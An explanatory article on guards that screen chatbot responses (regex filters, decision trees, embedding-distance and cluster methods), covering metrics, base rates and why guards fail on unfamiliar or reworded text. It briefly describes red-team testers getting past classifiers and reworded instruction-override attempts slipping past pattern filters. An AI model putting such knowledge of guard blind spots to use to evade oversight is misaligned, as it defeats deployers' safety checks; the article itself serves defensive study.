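# Guards on language model responses: how classifiers and filters are trained, what labelled data they need, and why they may fail on unseen outputs

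## What does a guard on a model's responses decide, and how is it judged?

A guard is a component, separate from a language model, that reads what a user sends to the model or what the model writes back, and decides whether to allow it. Companies use guards because a general-purpose language model can write about almost anything, while the company deploying it (the deployer) wants only a narrow range of responses, such as answers about its own product, and nothing that could hurt a customer. A guard may consist of hand-written rules, a measure of distance from known examples, or a second language model that classifies text. The deployer can adjust the guard without retraining the model it checks.

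Instead of adding a guard, a deployer can instruct the chatbot to stay on topic, but some models often fail to follow that instruction. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) gave open models from 2024 and 2025 a narrow role and told them to refuse everything else. The largest Qwen-3 model refused 99% of plainly off-topic questions in English, Llama-3.3 refused 70% and the small Llama-3.1 refused 25%. The test concerned prompts and included no separate guard, but the lower refusal rates show why deployers want one.

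### One question, two checks

Suppose a company that sells tax software runs a support chatbot, and a customer asks how often a tax report is due. The question (the prompt) first goes to an input guard. If it passes, the language model writes a response, perhaps after searching the company's documents. A guard then checks the response, and the customer sees it only if it passes too. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes this layout at Uber, where one guard model does both checks. The customer has to wait for both, so Uber wants at least 90% of guard calls to finish within 100 milliseconds.

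A guard can also check a response while the model is still writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard at the AI company Anthropic that does this in batches of words as they appear.

What happens to a bad response is a separate choice. The simplest action, described in the survey *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), is to block the response and show a stock refusal. The system can instead discard the response and let the model try again. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) allows a fixed number of attempts, after which the chatbot declines to answer. Doubtful cases can also go to a member of staff. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends that every deployment state whether it filters prompts, responses or both, at what point it blocks, and what the user gets instead.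 These details are needed to compare two guards.

The benefit of adding a response check to a prompt check is debatable. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) compared a prompt check alone with a prompt check plus a review of selected responses. When both set-ups refused equally many harmless prompts, the review added little. But the study measured whether the system delivered a response to a harmful prompt, not whether the response was harmful, so correctly letting through a harmless reply to a harmful prompt did not count in the response check's favour.

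### Why "once a year" can be right or wrong

A guard on responses may read the response alone or the prompt and response together. Emde and colleagues built a guard that judges the response largely without the prompt, and they illustrate a limitation of this approach: a guard that reads only the response cannot distinguish a suitable answer from an unsuitable one when the wording is the same. In their example, a tax chatbot can appropriately answer "Once a year" to a question about tax reports, but the same answer to "How often should I shower?" is out-of-domain and bad advice.

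The guard from Emde and colleagues compares how probable the response is under the chatbot's model with how probable it is under a small model trained only on in-domain text. The small model is not given the prompt, so that nothing a user types can directly affect the probability it assigns. As a partial remedy for the shower problem, they suggest training the chatbot to be explicit and repeat the subject of the question in its answer.

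Cunningham and colleagues instead had one guard read the prompt and response together, because a response can look harmless by itself and still be harmful as an answer to what the user asked. Testers who tried to get past the guards found fewer than half as many serious gaps per attempt with this single guard as with two guards that read the prompt and response separately (the comparison rests on 2 gaps against 13). The single guard used about 50% more computing.

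When a guard reads both the request and the reply, it can be unclear which one it is judging. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) separates the two. If a user asks for a defamatory message about a coworker and the chatbot refuses, the conversation contains harmful intent but no harmful content. A guard meant only to stop harmful responses should let the refusal through. If a user innocently asks for a summary of a forum thread and the summary repeats someone's harassment, the content is harmful even though the intent is not. Berlin and Swanda judge whole conversations because earlier turns can change what a reply means.

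### Off-topic, unsafe and unfamiliar

A guard can decide whether a response falls within the range of content the deployer wants (in-domain or out-of-domain) and whether it could do harm (safe or unsafe). People often confuse these two decisions. For the tax chatbot, all four combinations occur. The filing deadline is in-domain and safe, a scheme for hiding income from the tax office is in-domain and unsafe, a love poem is out-of-domain and safe, and a recipe for a poisonous gas is out-of-domain and unsafe.

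The deployer decides what the domain covers and doesn't need to block everything outside it. Emde and colleagues consider a medical chatbot that repeats "The sky is blue". This is out-of-domain, but it harms no one and nobody has a motive to extract it, so a deployer can reasonably ignore it. A love poem from the same chatbot is also harmless, but the deployer may want to block it because users who get free poems from a medical service add to its computing bill.

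A guard that is good at catching adversarial messages can be poor at catching out-of-domain ones. In tests by Pal and colleagues, a language model given only a general description of each chatbot's purpose caught 92.6% of adversarial messages but 57.3% of out-of-domain ones, most of which were harmless. A guard that worked from a list of forbidden intents caught 87.2% of adversarial messages and 14.5% of out-of-domain ones. Out-of-domain answers tend to be harder to spot than attacks because they can look like any other competent answer. These figures combine user prompts and chatbot responses, so they don't show how well either guard did on responses alone.

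Out-of-domain is also different from out-of-distribution, which means unlike the data the guard learned from. If the government introduces a new tax on holiday lets and the chatbot explains it correctly, the response is in-domain. But if the guard's examples all predate the tax, the response is out-of-distribution, and the guard may block it. A message can also be in-distribution but out-of-domain. Pal and colleagues took messages that were valid for one chatbot, such as a travel assistant, and presented them to the guard of another, such as a banking assistant. They describe these messages as "fluent and in-distribution yet out of scope". The literature can be confusing because "OOD" can stand for either term, and Emde and colleagues use it for both.

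Distribution shift is a difference between the data a guard learned from and the data it meets in use. A deployer can cause it without any change of subject by replacing the language model behind the chatbot, which changes the wording, length and recurring patterns of the responses the guard reads. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) offers some evidence that this matters. The study had eight language models respond to the same 6,795 harmful questions and counted how often a guard changed its verdict on a response when retrieved documents were added to the accompanying prompt. Of the eight models, Gemma-7b-it produced the responses with the fewest reversals for two versions of Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, but the most for a guard based on GPT-oss-20B. If the documents make no difference to whether a response is acceptable, a reversal means that one of the two verdicts is wrong.

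### Scores, thresholds and mistakes

A test finds a guard's mistakes by comparing its decisions with labels, the classes that a person or machine has assigned to the examples as correct. Berlin and Swanda had three people label 392 conversations using the same detailed written definitions, and in about 30% of cases the three did not all agree on whether the user was seeking help with a non-violent crime. Some of the guard errors a test records will therefore be labelling errors or real disagreements about the correct class.

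Most guards don't produce a bare yes or no. They produce a score, say between 0 and 1, for how likely the response is to deserve blocking, and the threshold is the score at which the guard switches from allowing to blocking. Once the threshold is fixed, three measures describe the result:

- Recall is the share of responses that should be blocked which the guard does block.
- The false positive rate is the share of acceptable responses which the guard wrongly blocks.
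- Precision is the share of blocked responses that deserved it.

Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. Deployers therefore often choose the false positive rate they can tolerate and accept the recall that results. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, set thresholds so that their guards would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. A threshold chosen on one dataset may not work as well on another. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* found that one well-known set of harmful prompts received much higher scores than another, so a threshold that works very well on the first set can catch a much smaller share of the second.

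AUC measures a guard's scores without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the guard gives a random bad example a higher score than a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC can reveal little about how well a guard works in use, as an older test on prompts shows. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) scored prompts by their similarity to a description of the chatbot's task. The AUC was 0.89, but at the chosen threshold the guard missed 58% of off-topic prompts. Another method in the same test had a recall of 93% and a precision of 53%. That precision is only three points higher than a guard would get by blocking everything, because half of the generated prompts were off-topic.

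All these measures are informative only on examples the guard has not learned from. Developers split their labelled data into a training set that the guard learns from, a validation set for choosing the threshold and comparing versions, and a test set that they don't use until the end. A guard overfits when it learns features of the training examples that do not hold for new ones. The gap between its error rates on training examples and new ones shows how badly it overfits. If it gets 1% of the training examples wrong and 9% of new ones, the gap is 8 percentage points.

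A guard can overfit even if nobody retrains a model. Pal and colleagues improved their guard by reading its mistakes and rewording the list of things each chatbot may do, which could easily have produced a list that fit only those mistakes. To check for this, they split their test messages in half, revised the list using errors from one half, and scored it on the other. The revised list reached 96.0% accuracy on the second half, compared with 92.4% for the original list on the first half. This is decent evidence against overfitting. It is much weaker evidence about how the guard handles distribution shift, because both halves came from the same generators and share their quirks, and about 17% of the messages in the main collection are repeats.

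### When nearly every response is fine

Test sets often contain about as many bad examples as good ones, but real traffic rarely does, and this difference has a large effect on precision. In an example with 10,000 responses from the tax chatbot, the base rate, or share of responses that are out-of-domain, is 1%. The guard has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 2%, which most people would consider good.

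| | Blocked | Shown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-domain | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| In-domain | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

The guard catches 95 of the 100 out-of-domain responses and wrongly blocks 198 of the 9,900 good ones. Only 95 of its 293 blocks are correct, a precision of about 32%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor measure here because a guard that never blocks anything would score 99%, higher than this guard's 98%.

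With recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and base rate *b*, the general formula is

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is small, precision depends mostly on the false positive rate. For the guard in the example to reach 90% precision without losing recall, its false positive rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%.

Published results look different after this correction. Pal and colleagues report a precision of 96.3% for their best configuration, on 2,000 messages of which almost exactly half deserved blocking. If only 1% of messages deserved blocking, precision would be about 21% at the same recall (95.3%) and false positive rate (3.6%). Emde and colleagues, who judged responses, found a threshold for medical question answering that rejected 99% of out-of-domain answers and only 1% of in-domain ones. If 1% of answers were out of domain, half of that guard's blocks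 would still be wrong.

Live guards are also hard to measure because bad responses are rare, so a random sample of traffic contains few of them. Berlin and Swanda instead drew 200 suspected cases and 1,000 presumably clean ones for each category, then weighted the results to match the proportions in real traffic. Counting blocks is easier, but as Pal and colleagues point out, block rates become error rates only once someone has labelled the examples. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of live traffic. Wrongful blocks therefore cannot exceed 5 in 10,000 conversations, which is impressive, but the flag rate doesn't show how many harmful conversations got through.

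How much a precision of 32% matters depends on what the system does after it blocks a response. If it writes a new one, the 198 false alarms make some customers wait a little longer. If it sends every blocked response to staff, they will spend two-thirds of their time reading answers that had nothing wrong with them.

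## How do hand-written rules and decision trees sort responses?

The simplest guard is a rule-based filter, for which people write down the conditions that make a response unacceptable. For the tax chatbot, a word list might block any response that contains a swear word or a competitor's name, and format checks might block any response that is longer than 2,000 characters or lacks a date where the form needs one.

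Many filters also use regular expressions, patterns that each describe a set of strings. For example, "three digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen, four digits" matches every US social security number. NVIDIA's *Regular Expression Detection Integration* includes that pattern among its examples. It is part of the documentation for NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source toolkit for adding guards to chatbots. When a response matches a pattern, the toolkit shows the user a stock apology instead and logs the pattern so staff can see why it blocked the response.

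Pattern checks also take little compute because they need no calls to a language model, according to *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* from the software company Red Hat. In a demonstration in Red Hat's *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026), checking a prompt for one forbidden phrase took about 6 milliseconds, while a small language model trained as a classifier took about 90 milliseconds.

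The weakness of these filters is that they match strings rather than the meaning the deployer cares about. One of NVIDIA's sample patterns for responses is the word "confidential". Suppose the tax company adopts it to stop the chatbot from leaking internal documents. The filter will block the harmless sentence "The tax office keeps your return confidential" and let through "This price list is for staff only, but here it is".

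Rewriting the pattern to fix one mistake often creates another. NVIDIA notes that a whole-word pattern for "password" doesn't match "passwords". But without the whole-word condition, a rule against "ass" would block any response that mentions a tax assessment. Small errors are also easy to overlook. Another of the sample patterns, for "internal use only", allows a hyphen, an underscore or nothing between the words, but not a space, so it misses the phrase as most people type it.

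### Passing a fixed list of examples

Hand-written rules need no training set, because their author supplies the knowledge that a learning algorithm would have to get from examples. The author still needs examples to check the rules against, and will usually change a rule when it gets one wrong. After enough changes, the rules are fitted to those examples, so a perfect score on them is poor evidence of how well the rules will sort other responses.

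The Red Hat demonstration, which judged prompts rather than responses, started with one forbidden phrase and expanded it to 35 patterns meant to catch attempts to override a chatbot's instructions. The longer list got all five easy examples right, but it missed four reworded attempts and blocked four harmless requests, including one to enter recovery mode on a laptop and one to turn off a webcam filter. The small classifier got 12 of the 13 prompts right. The comparison favors the classifier because eight of the prompts were included to show the patterns failing. Also, 13 hand-picked prompts can't be used to estimate either method's error rate.

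The author could add exceptions for laptops and webcams, and the patterns might then pass those examples too, but they might still block the next user who wants to enter dark mode. To find out, a deployer needs labelled examples that nobody consulted while writing the rules. Pal and colleagues, for example, set aside the second half of their messages when they revised their list of permitted tasks.

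### Scripted conversations

A deployer can also write rules for the course of a conversation instead of its wording. The original version of NVIDIA's toolkit, which Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023), in *NeMo Guardrails*, describe, has its own language for such scripts, called Colang. A script might say that if a user asks about politics, the chatbot tells them it can't answer. The toolkit applies it in three steps:

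1. A language model reduces the user's message to a short description of its meaning, such as "ask about politics". The toolkit helps by showing the model similar messages that the developer has already described.
2. If the description matches a script, the script fixes the next step. Otherwise the language model chooses one.
3. The language model writes a response that carries out the step.

These rules are only partly hand-written. People specify what should happen when a user asks about politics, but a language model classifies whether a message is about politics, and it can be wrong. The model also produces new scripts for requests that the existing ones don't cover. In an example from Rebedea and colleagues, a travel chatbot with a script for booking bus tickets should produce a similar one for flights, which is useful if the company sells flights but a problem otherwise.

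The scripts also need examples. In tests of how well the toolkit handled bank customers' messages, which covered 77 kinds of request, it needed at least three sample messages per kind to perform well. A script can steer the chatbot away from a subject, but someone still has to check what the chatbot wrote.

### How a tree chooses its questions

A decision tree is a series of yes/no questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. It can look just like a set of hand-written rules, but an algorithm picks the questions based on labelled responses.

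The standard algorithm for building a decision tree, CART (classification and regression trees), dates from 1984. *ACT* (Grari, Arni and colleagues, 2025) sets out its steps. CART tries every available question on the labelled examples, keeps the one that best separates the classes, and then repeats the search within each of the two resulting groups. It stops splitting a group when the group contains only one class or reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of questions in a row. Each final group, called a leaf, takes the label of the majority of its examples.

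To compare questions, CART needs a measure of how mixed a group is. It normally uses Gini impurity:

Gini = 1 − Σ *p*ₖ²,

where *p*ₖ is the share of the group that belongs to class *k*. This is the chance that two random draws from the group, putting the first back before the second, have different labels. With two classes it runs from 0, when all the labels agree, to 0.5, when the group is evenly split.

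Suppose the tax company has labelled 100 responses, half in-domain and half out-of-domain. One candidate question is whether the response names the company's product.

| Group | In-domain | Out-of-domain | Gini impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All responses | 50 | 50 | 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.50 |
| Names the product | 40 | 10 | 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32 |
| Doesn't name the product | 10 | 40 | 1 − (0.2² + 0.8²) = 0.32 |

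CART averages the impurity of the two new groups, weighted by their size, which here gives 0.32. Splitting by whether the response is longer than 100 words would lower impurity only to 0.48 if it divided the examples into groups of 30/20 and 20/30, so CART splits on the product question first.

The algorithm then searches for another question within each group. Suppose 8 of the 50 responses that name the product also mention a competitor, and all 8 are out-of-domain. Asking about competitors puts those 8 in a pure group and leaves 40 in-domain and 2 out-of-domain responses in the other, so the average impurity on this branch drops from 0.32 to about 0.08. If the algorithm stops here, the tree has three leaves and is easy to read. It allows a response that names the product and no competitor, and blocks the rest.

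The share of out-of-domain examples in a leaf also serves as a score. In this tree the scores are 5%, 80% and 100%. With a threshold of 50%, the tree blocks 48 of the 50 out-of-domain responses but also 10 of the 50 in-domain ones, perhaps short answers like "The deadline is 31 January". A deployer who finds this too strict has few other settings to choose from, because the tree has only three leaves. With a threshold of 90%, it blocks only the 8 responses that mention a competitor.

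The scores also reflect the even mix of training examples. If 1% of all responses are out-of-domain, only about 4% of the responses in the leaf with a score of 80% will be out-of-domain.

### When each example gets its own leaf

Each extra level of questions can double the number of leaves. Ten levels allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves, enough to give each of 1,000 labelled responses its own. Real trees are lopsided and usually need more than ten levels to separate every example. Without a limit, CART keeps splitting until it has separated them all, unless two responses with different labels have identical features.

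A tree with only one training example per leaf makes no mistakes on those examples, but this is little evidence that it will sort new responses correctly. If someone wrongly labelled a good answer about filing deadlines as out-of-domain, the tree will contain a chain of questions that leads to that answer and blocks any response that resembles it. Every score is also 0 or 1, so changing the threshold between them has no effect.

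Grari and colleagues measured how tree depth affects accuracy on five collections of text, none of them chatbot responses. Their trees split texts by word weights, which are high for words that are common in one text and rare in the others. On patients' descriptions of their symptoms, accuracy on the 600 training examples rose steadily from 82.0% with two levels to 88.8% with five. Accuracy on 600 new descriptions rose from 77.5% with two levels to 78.8% with three, fell to 73.7% with four and rose again to 76.3% with five. The fall amounts to about 31 descriptions, and the smaller changes could be chance. On spam emails, the fifth level still helped. The right depth depends on the data, so a deployer should choose it using the validation set.

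There are several ways to limit overfitting:

- **Depth limits** cap the number of questions in a row. A related limit sets a minimum number of examples per leaf, so that no single response gets its own.
- **Pruning** lets the tree grow and then removes branches that don't earn their place. A common method charges a fixed penalty for each leaf and cuts any branch that reduces the training error by less than it costs. The validation set determines the size of the penalty.
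- **A random forest** trains hundreds of trees and averages their scores. Each tree gets its own random draw of the examples, which leaves out about 37% of them, and can choose from only a random selection of features at each split. The trees therefore overfit in different ways, and much of the error cancels out. A mislabelled response can't distort the trees that never saw it.
- **Boosted trees** are built one after another. Each is small and learns to correct the errors that remain after the trees before it, and the algorithm adds only a fraction of each correction. XGBoost, a widely used version, also penalises extra leaves and large corrections. Later trees can end up chasing labelling errors, so developers often stop adding trees when accuracy on the validation set stops improving.

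Grari and colleagues trained XGBoost on the same word weights. The table compares a single five-level tree with 200 boosted trees of up to four levels each, and gives accuracy first on training examples and then on new ones.

| Texts | Single tree | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Spam and ordinary emails | 94.7% / 92.7% | 100.0% / 96.0% |
| Prompts, some trying to get past safety rules | 94.3% / 91.9% | 99.0% / 96.8% |
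| Descriptions of symptoms | 88.8% / 76.3% | 99.8% / 83.0% |
| Film reviews | 76.2% / 66.8% | 99.8% / 75.5% |
| Profiles of bank customers | 66.7% / 63.2% | 93.2% / 55.3% |

On the first four collections, XGBoost got nearly every training example right and beat the single tree on new examples, though its gap between training and test accuracy was wider on three of the four. A smaller gap therefore doesn't make a better guard, and a deployer choosing between two guards should compare them on new examples. XGBoost did worst on the bank profiles, where the task was to predict which customers would leave. It scored 93.2% in training and 55.3% on new customers, where guessing would have scored 50%.

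### Better questions than "which words?"

The quality of a decision tree is limited by the questions it can use to split texts, and questions about single words are poor ones. Some of the trees that Grari and colleagues built from word weights split on "our" and "any", so a reader can learn almost nothing from them about why a text ended up in one class.

Developers were already working around this before large language models. Agrawal, Suri and Menon (2019), in *A Trustworthy, Responsible and Interpretable System to Handle Chit Chat*, describe a Microsoft classifier from 2018 that separated small talk from requests for information or help with a task. It judged user queries to route small talk to suitable replies. In a bot that should only do tasks, though, the same decision would separate in-domain queries from out-of-domain ones.

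Its decision tree had at most five levels and combined two scores instead of using the words directly. One score came from a support vector machine, a classifier that weighs features of the text, in this case short runs of words and characters. The other came from a small neural network that took as input an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that similar texts get similar numbers. Five levels allow at most 32 leaves, and Agrawal and colleagues had about 30,000 positive examples (small talk) and 300,000 negative ones, so the average leaf could hold over 10,000 examples. The tree therefore had little room to memorise examples, though the two classifiers that fed it had far more.

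People labelled only some of those 330,000 examples. Four judges labelled each query in a core set, and a query counted as small talk only if at least three of them said so. The team then added unjudged queries, which it labelled by rules of thumb. Queries about the weather or maps became negative examples. If a query had triggered a web search and the results left the user dissatisfied, it became a positive example, on the theory that the user had wanted to chat. Judged examples counted five times as much in training as the others. The judges found the task difficult, and all four agreed on the intent of a small-talk query only 77% of the time.

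The finished system found 80.2% of small talk, and 94.9% of what it flagged was small talk. As with hand-written rules, developers could quickly correct its mistakes by hand. If users complained that the bot treated "Is it raining in Delhi?" as chat, a developer could lower the weight of that run of words, though with the same risk of fitting the classifier to a list of complaints.

Grari and colleagues instead used a language model to answer the tree's questions. At each split, their system drafts a yes/no question in plain English, has the model answer it for every training example, measures the Gini impurity and rewrites the question to reduce it. On prompts that might be attempts to get past safety rules, the best of these trees reached 98.8% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for the best tree that used word weights. The advantage depends heavily on the model. On the symptom descriptions,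 only one of the four language models beat the word-weight tree. Trees of up to four levels also needed about three model answers per text, so they lose much of the speed that makes trees attractive.

### Trees on embeddings, and unfamiliar text

A tree can also split directly on the numbers in an embedding. This is fast, but a person can't interpret a question like "Is the 212th number above 0.03?" *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) compared seven classifiers that used embeddings to sort prompts into harmful and harmless. The best boosted trees caught 95.9% of harmful prompts with a precision of 95.2%. A random forest of 500 trees caught 95.2%, and logistic regression, which adds up weighted numbers, caught 94.7%. The forest needed 167 milliseconds per prompt, too slow for a company with a target like Uber's 100 milliseconds, while the fastest boosted trees needed 38. On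 this task, the choice of classifier mattered less than the embedding.

The harmful test prompts came from three sources that the classifiers hadn't seen in training, which makes the test harder than most. But the harmless ones came from the same source as the harmless training prompts, so the classifiers may have partly learned to recognise that source. The boosted trees caught every example of two further kinds of unfamiliar harmful prompt, but none of a third kind until Ahmed and colleagues lowered the threshold to suit it. Their figures for harmless prompts conflict. A precision of 95.2% implies that the boosted trees blocked about 124 of the 2,000 harmless test prompts, but they also report that none of the 2,000 scored above 0.027, far below the threshold of 0.25.

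Results are this uneven because a tree gives every text the score of the leaf it lands in, however little the text resembles the training examples there. If the tax company renames its product, the tree from the worked example will send all the responses that use the new name to the leaf with a score of 80% and block them. A forest wouldn't help, because averaging only cancels errors that differ from tree to tree, and all of its trees would make this same error after being trained on responses with the old name.

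Results from a different task suggest that replacing the model behind a chatbot could also make decision trees less accurate. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) tested classifiers that tell machine-written answers from human ones. The answers were first matched for length, so that classifiers couldn't rely on language models' tendency to write more than people. XGBoost, using measures of style such as how often stock AI phrases occur, matched small language models trained for the task, which had an AUC of at least 0.994 on new answers of the kind they had learned from. But none of the detectors, including the trees, stayed accurate across both different models and different subjects. A domain guard may be less affected, because machine writing style probably varies between models more than the subject of a tax answer does. A company that changes models should still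 test its trees again on labelled responses from the new one.

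## How can clusters and distances mark out a domain without off-topic examples?

A decision tree learns from labelled examples of both in-domain and out-of-domain responses. A tax company has plenty of in-domain responses because its support staff write them every day, but it can't collect a representative sample of everything else, which includes love poems, advice about boilers and subjects nobody has thought of. A tree trained only on tax answers and love poems learns to separate those two, so it may misclassify advice about boilers.

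Distance-based guards start from in-domain texts, which the company can sample. They record where these texts lie and refuse anything too far away. In principle this needs no out-of-domain examples, but it is hard to choose the cutoff distance without any. The guard from Emde and colleagues also starts from in-domain text, but compares probabilities instead of distances.

### Measuring distance between texts

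The basic procedure has four steps:

1. An embedding model converts each in-domain example into a list of several hundred numbers. Developers usually download this model ready-made, so their own examples don't have to teach it what words mean.
2. The guard averages those lists, number by number, to get a centre, or centroid.
3. When the chatbot writes a new response, the same model embeds it, and the guard measures its distance from the centre.
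4. If the distance is above the threshold, the guard blocks the response.

A common measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths:

cosine(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|).

The cosine similarity between a response's embedding and the centre of a cluster is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A guard that uses this measure blocks responses whose similarity to the centre is too low.

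Cosine similarity takes no account of the fact that in-domain texts spread out further in some directions than in others. Mahalanobis distance does:

*d*(*x*) = √((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)).

Here *μ* is the centre, and Σ, the covariance matrix, describes how much the examples vary along each axis and how those variations go together. Suppose tax answers have standard deviations of 3 and 0.5 along two uncorrelated axes. A response 3 units from the centre along the first axis has a distance of 1, which is unremarkable, but the same 3 units along the second axis give a distance of 6.

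The drawback is that Σ has many entries to estimate. Embeddings of 768 numbers, a common size, give it 295,296 different entries. With fewer than 769 examples, Σ has no inverse, so the developer has to simplify it.

A single centre also poorly summarises a domain that covers several subjects. The standard way to find several centres is k-means clustering. The developer picks a number of clusters, *k*, and the algorithm starts with *k* provisional centres. It assigns each example to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the examples assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The guard then measures the distance from a new response to the nearest centre.

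If *k*, the number of clusters, is too small, a centre can end up between two subjects, where there are no examples. If *k* equals the number of examples, the guard compares each new response with individual old ones, so a single mislabelled example can let similar bad responses through.

### When the domain grows

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, so that every response was a point on a map. The tax company has four approved responses about income tax, at (1, 1), (1, 3), (3, 1) and (3, 3). Their centre is (2, 2), each is about 1.4 away from it, and the company sets the distance threshold at 2.

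The government then introduces its tax on holiday lets, and the chatbot explains it correctly in a response at (7, 1.5). The guard blocks the response because it is 5.0 from the centre. Raising the threshold enough to allow it would also allow a love poem at (4.5, 5), which is only 3.9 from the centre.

The company therefore approves four responses about the new tax, at (6, 1), (6, 3), (8, 1) and (8, 3). It can recompute a single centre for all eight examples, which puts it at (4.5, 2), or run k-means with *k* = 2, which finds centres at (2, 2) and (7, 2). (From an unlucky start, k-means can settle on a worse pair, so developers run it several times and keep the tightest clusters.)

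| Response | Distance from old centre | Distance from recomputed centre | Distance from nearer of two centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax, at (1, 1) | 1.4 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| Holiday lets, at (7, 1.5) | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Love poem, at (4.5, 5) | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.9 |

With the recomputed centre, the threshold has to be at least 3.6 to accept the old income tax answer, and a threshold that high also accepts the poem. With two centres, a threshold of 2 accepts both tax answers and refuses the poem. But the second centre helps only after someone has noticed the wrongful blocks and approved examples of the new subject.

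### How far is too far?

The company can set a threshold using only in-domain examples, for instance at the distance that 95% of approved responses fall within. If new in-domain responses resemble the old ones, the false positive rate will be about 5%. To measure recall, however, the company has to test some out-of-domain responses. The threshold of 2 works in the example because the poem is 3.9 away, which the company couldn't have learned from its tax answers.

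Studies of these guards have mostly tested them on prompts, and have often used off-topic examples to tune them. Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi, in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, built two guards for a Japanese chatbot about export control, the rules on selling sensitive goods and technology abroad. They had only 86 on-topic questions, all written by an expert, and added 86 off-topic ones.

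The first guard averaged the embeddings of the on-topic questions and refused anything whose cosine similarity to that average was too low. The off-topic questions affected only the threshold, which Rzepka and colleagues set at the value that sorted the 172 questions most accurately. The second guard was a support vector machine (SVM), which places the boundary to leave the widest gap between two classes. It relies much more on the off-topic examples, because they help determine the whole boundary.

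To test the guards in another language, Rzepka and colleagues translated 34 new off-topic questions into English. The SVM refused at least 33 of them with each of five embedding models. The centroid guard refused all 34 with three of the models, but only 27 and 28 with the other two.

These figures are hard to interpret because the study gives no refusal rates for acceptable questions. A guard that refused everything in English would get a perfect score. One of the perfect scores came from an embedding model trained only on Japanese, so the guard may just have been reacting to an unfamiliar language. On questions disguised to look on-topic, the centroid method consistently beat the SVM with only one of the five models, although the abstract presents the centroid method as more robust.

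### Fewer dimensions

Most of the numbers in an embedding may have little to do with whether a text is in-domain. Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues tried to discard the unhelpful ones when detecting off-topic questions to chatbots that answer from a fixed collection of documents (*Simple Methods Defend RAG Systems Well Against Real-World Attacks*, 2025, revised as *Knowing When Not to Answer*, 2026).

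They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the documents' embeddings vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. The guard keeps some of these directions, called principal components, and describes each question only by its position along them.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compared two ways to choose components. The first keeps those with the most variation, which requires only in-domain documents. The second uses a statistical test to find those that best separate in-domain from out-of-domain questions, so it needs examples of both. For COVID-19 questions, only 4 of the 15 components that the test selected were among the 15 with the most variation.

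Their simplest guard draws a ball of fixed radius around a new question and takes a majority vote among the labelled training questions inside it. If the ball is empty, the guard refuses the question. Across 16 domains, with half the questions taken from other domains, this guard was right 90.9% of the time with components chosen by variation and 90.1% with components chosen by the test. Using outside examples to choose the components therefore didn't improve the guard's average accuracy, though it still used them in the vote.

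Guards that kept more dimensions were more accurate. An SVM with an average of 136 components reached 95.4%, and a comparison with the nearest training questions in all 768 dimensions reached 95.2%. Mahalanobis distance averaged 93.0%, but its accuracy ranged from 80.0% on questions about drug and alcohol use to 99.0% on COVID-19.

Accuracy fell sharply on new kinds of off-topic question. The next table shows four guards that learned to separate COVID-19 questions from questions about other subjects, such as chess and cooking. Its columns give results for new questions of the same kinds, hostile messages from users of the forum 4chan, and hostile questions that GPT-4o wrote, in that order. The Gaussian mixture represents each class as overlapping clusters, each with its own centre and spread, so it resembles k-means with Mahalanobis distance.

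| Guard | Familiar kinds | 4chan messages | Machine-written questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 98.5% | 64.3% | 53.3% |
| Logistic regression | 96.6% | 72.4% | 58.9% |
| SVM | 97.6% | 74.4% | 61.9% |
| Gaussian mixture | 94.2% | 73.7% | 63.0% |

One reason is that many of the machine-written questions were about vaccines, such as whether they install microchips. The difference between COVID-19 questions and chess questions doesn't help a guard refuse these. The label is also debatable, since a chatbot about vaccines might reasonably answer the microchip question.

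These guards can also fail on acceptable questions with new wording. The team had GPT-4o reword 150 COVID-19 questions so that they shared as few words as possible with the originals, and mixed them with 150 messages from 4chan. The ball guard accepted only 73 of the 150 acceptable questions. The Gaussian mixture accepted 134 but refused only 48 of the 4chan messages. GPT-4o, prompted to act as a guard with examples of both kinds, accepted 126 of the questions and refused 89 of the 4chan messages.

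Overall, the mixture was right 61% of the time and GPT-4o 72%. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues call these results comparable, but guessing would score 50%, so GPT-4o's margin over chance was about twice the mixture's. The mixture's advantage is speed, since it took about 26 microseconds per question once the embedding was available, while GPT-4o took 3.2 seconds.

### Clusters as labels

The 2025 version of the study also used clusters to create labels. It borrowed a method from image recognition that needs examples sorted into named classes, but the COVID-19 questions had no such classes. So the team ran k-means on the in-domain questions and used each question's cluster number, from 1 to 7, as its class.

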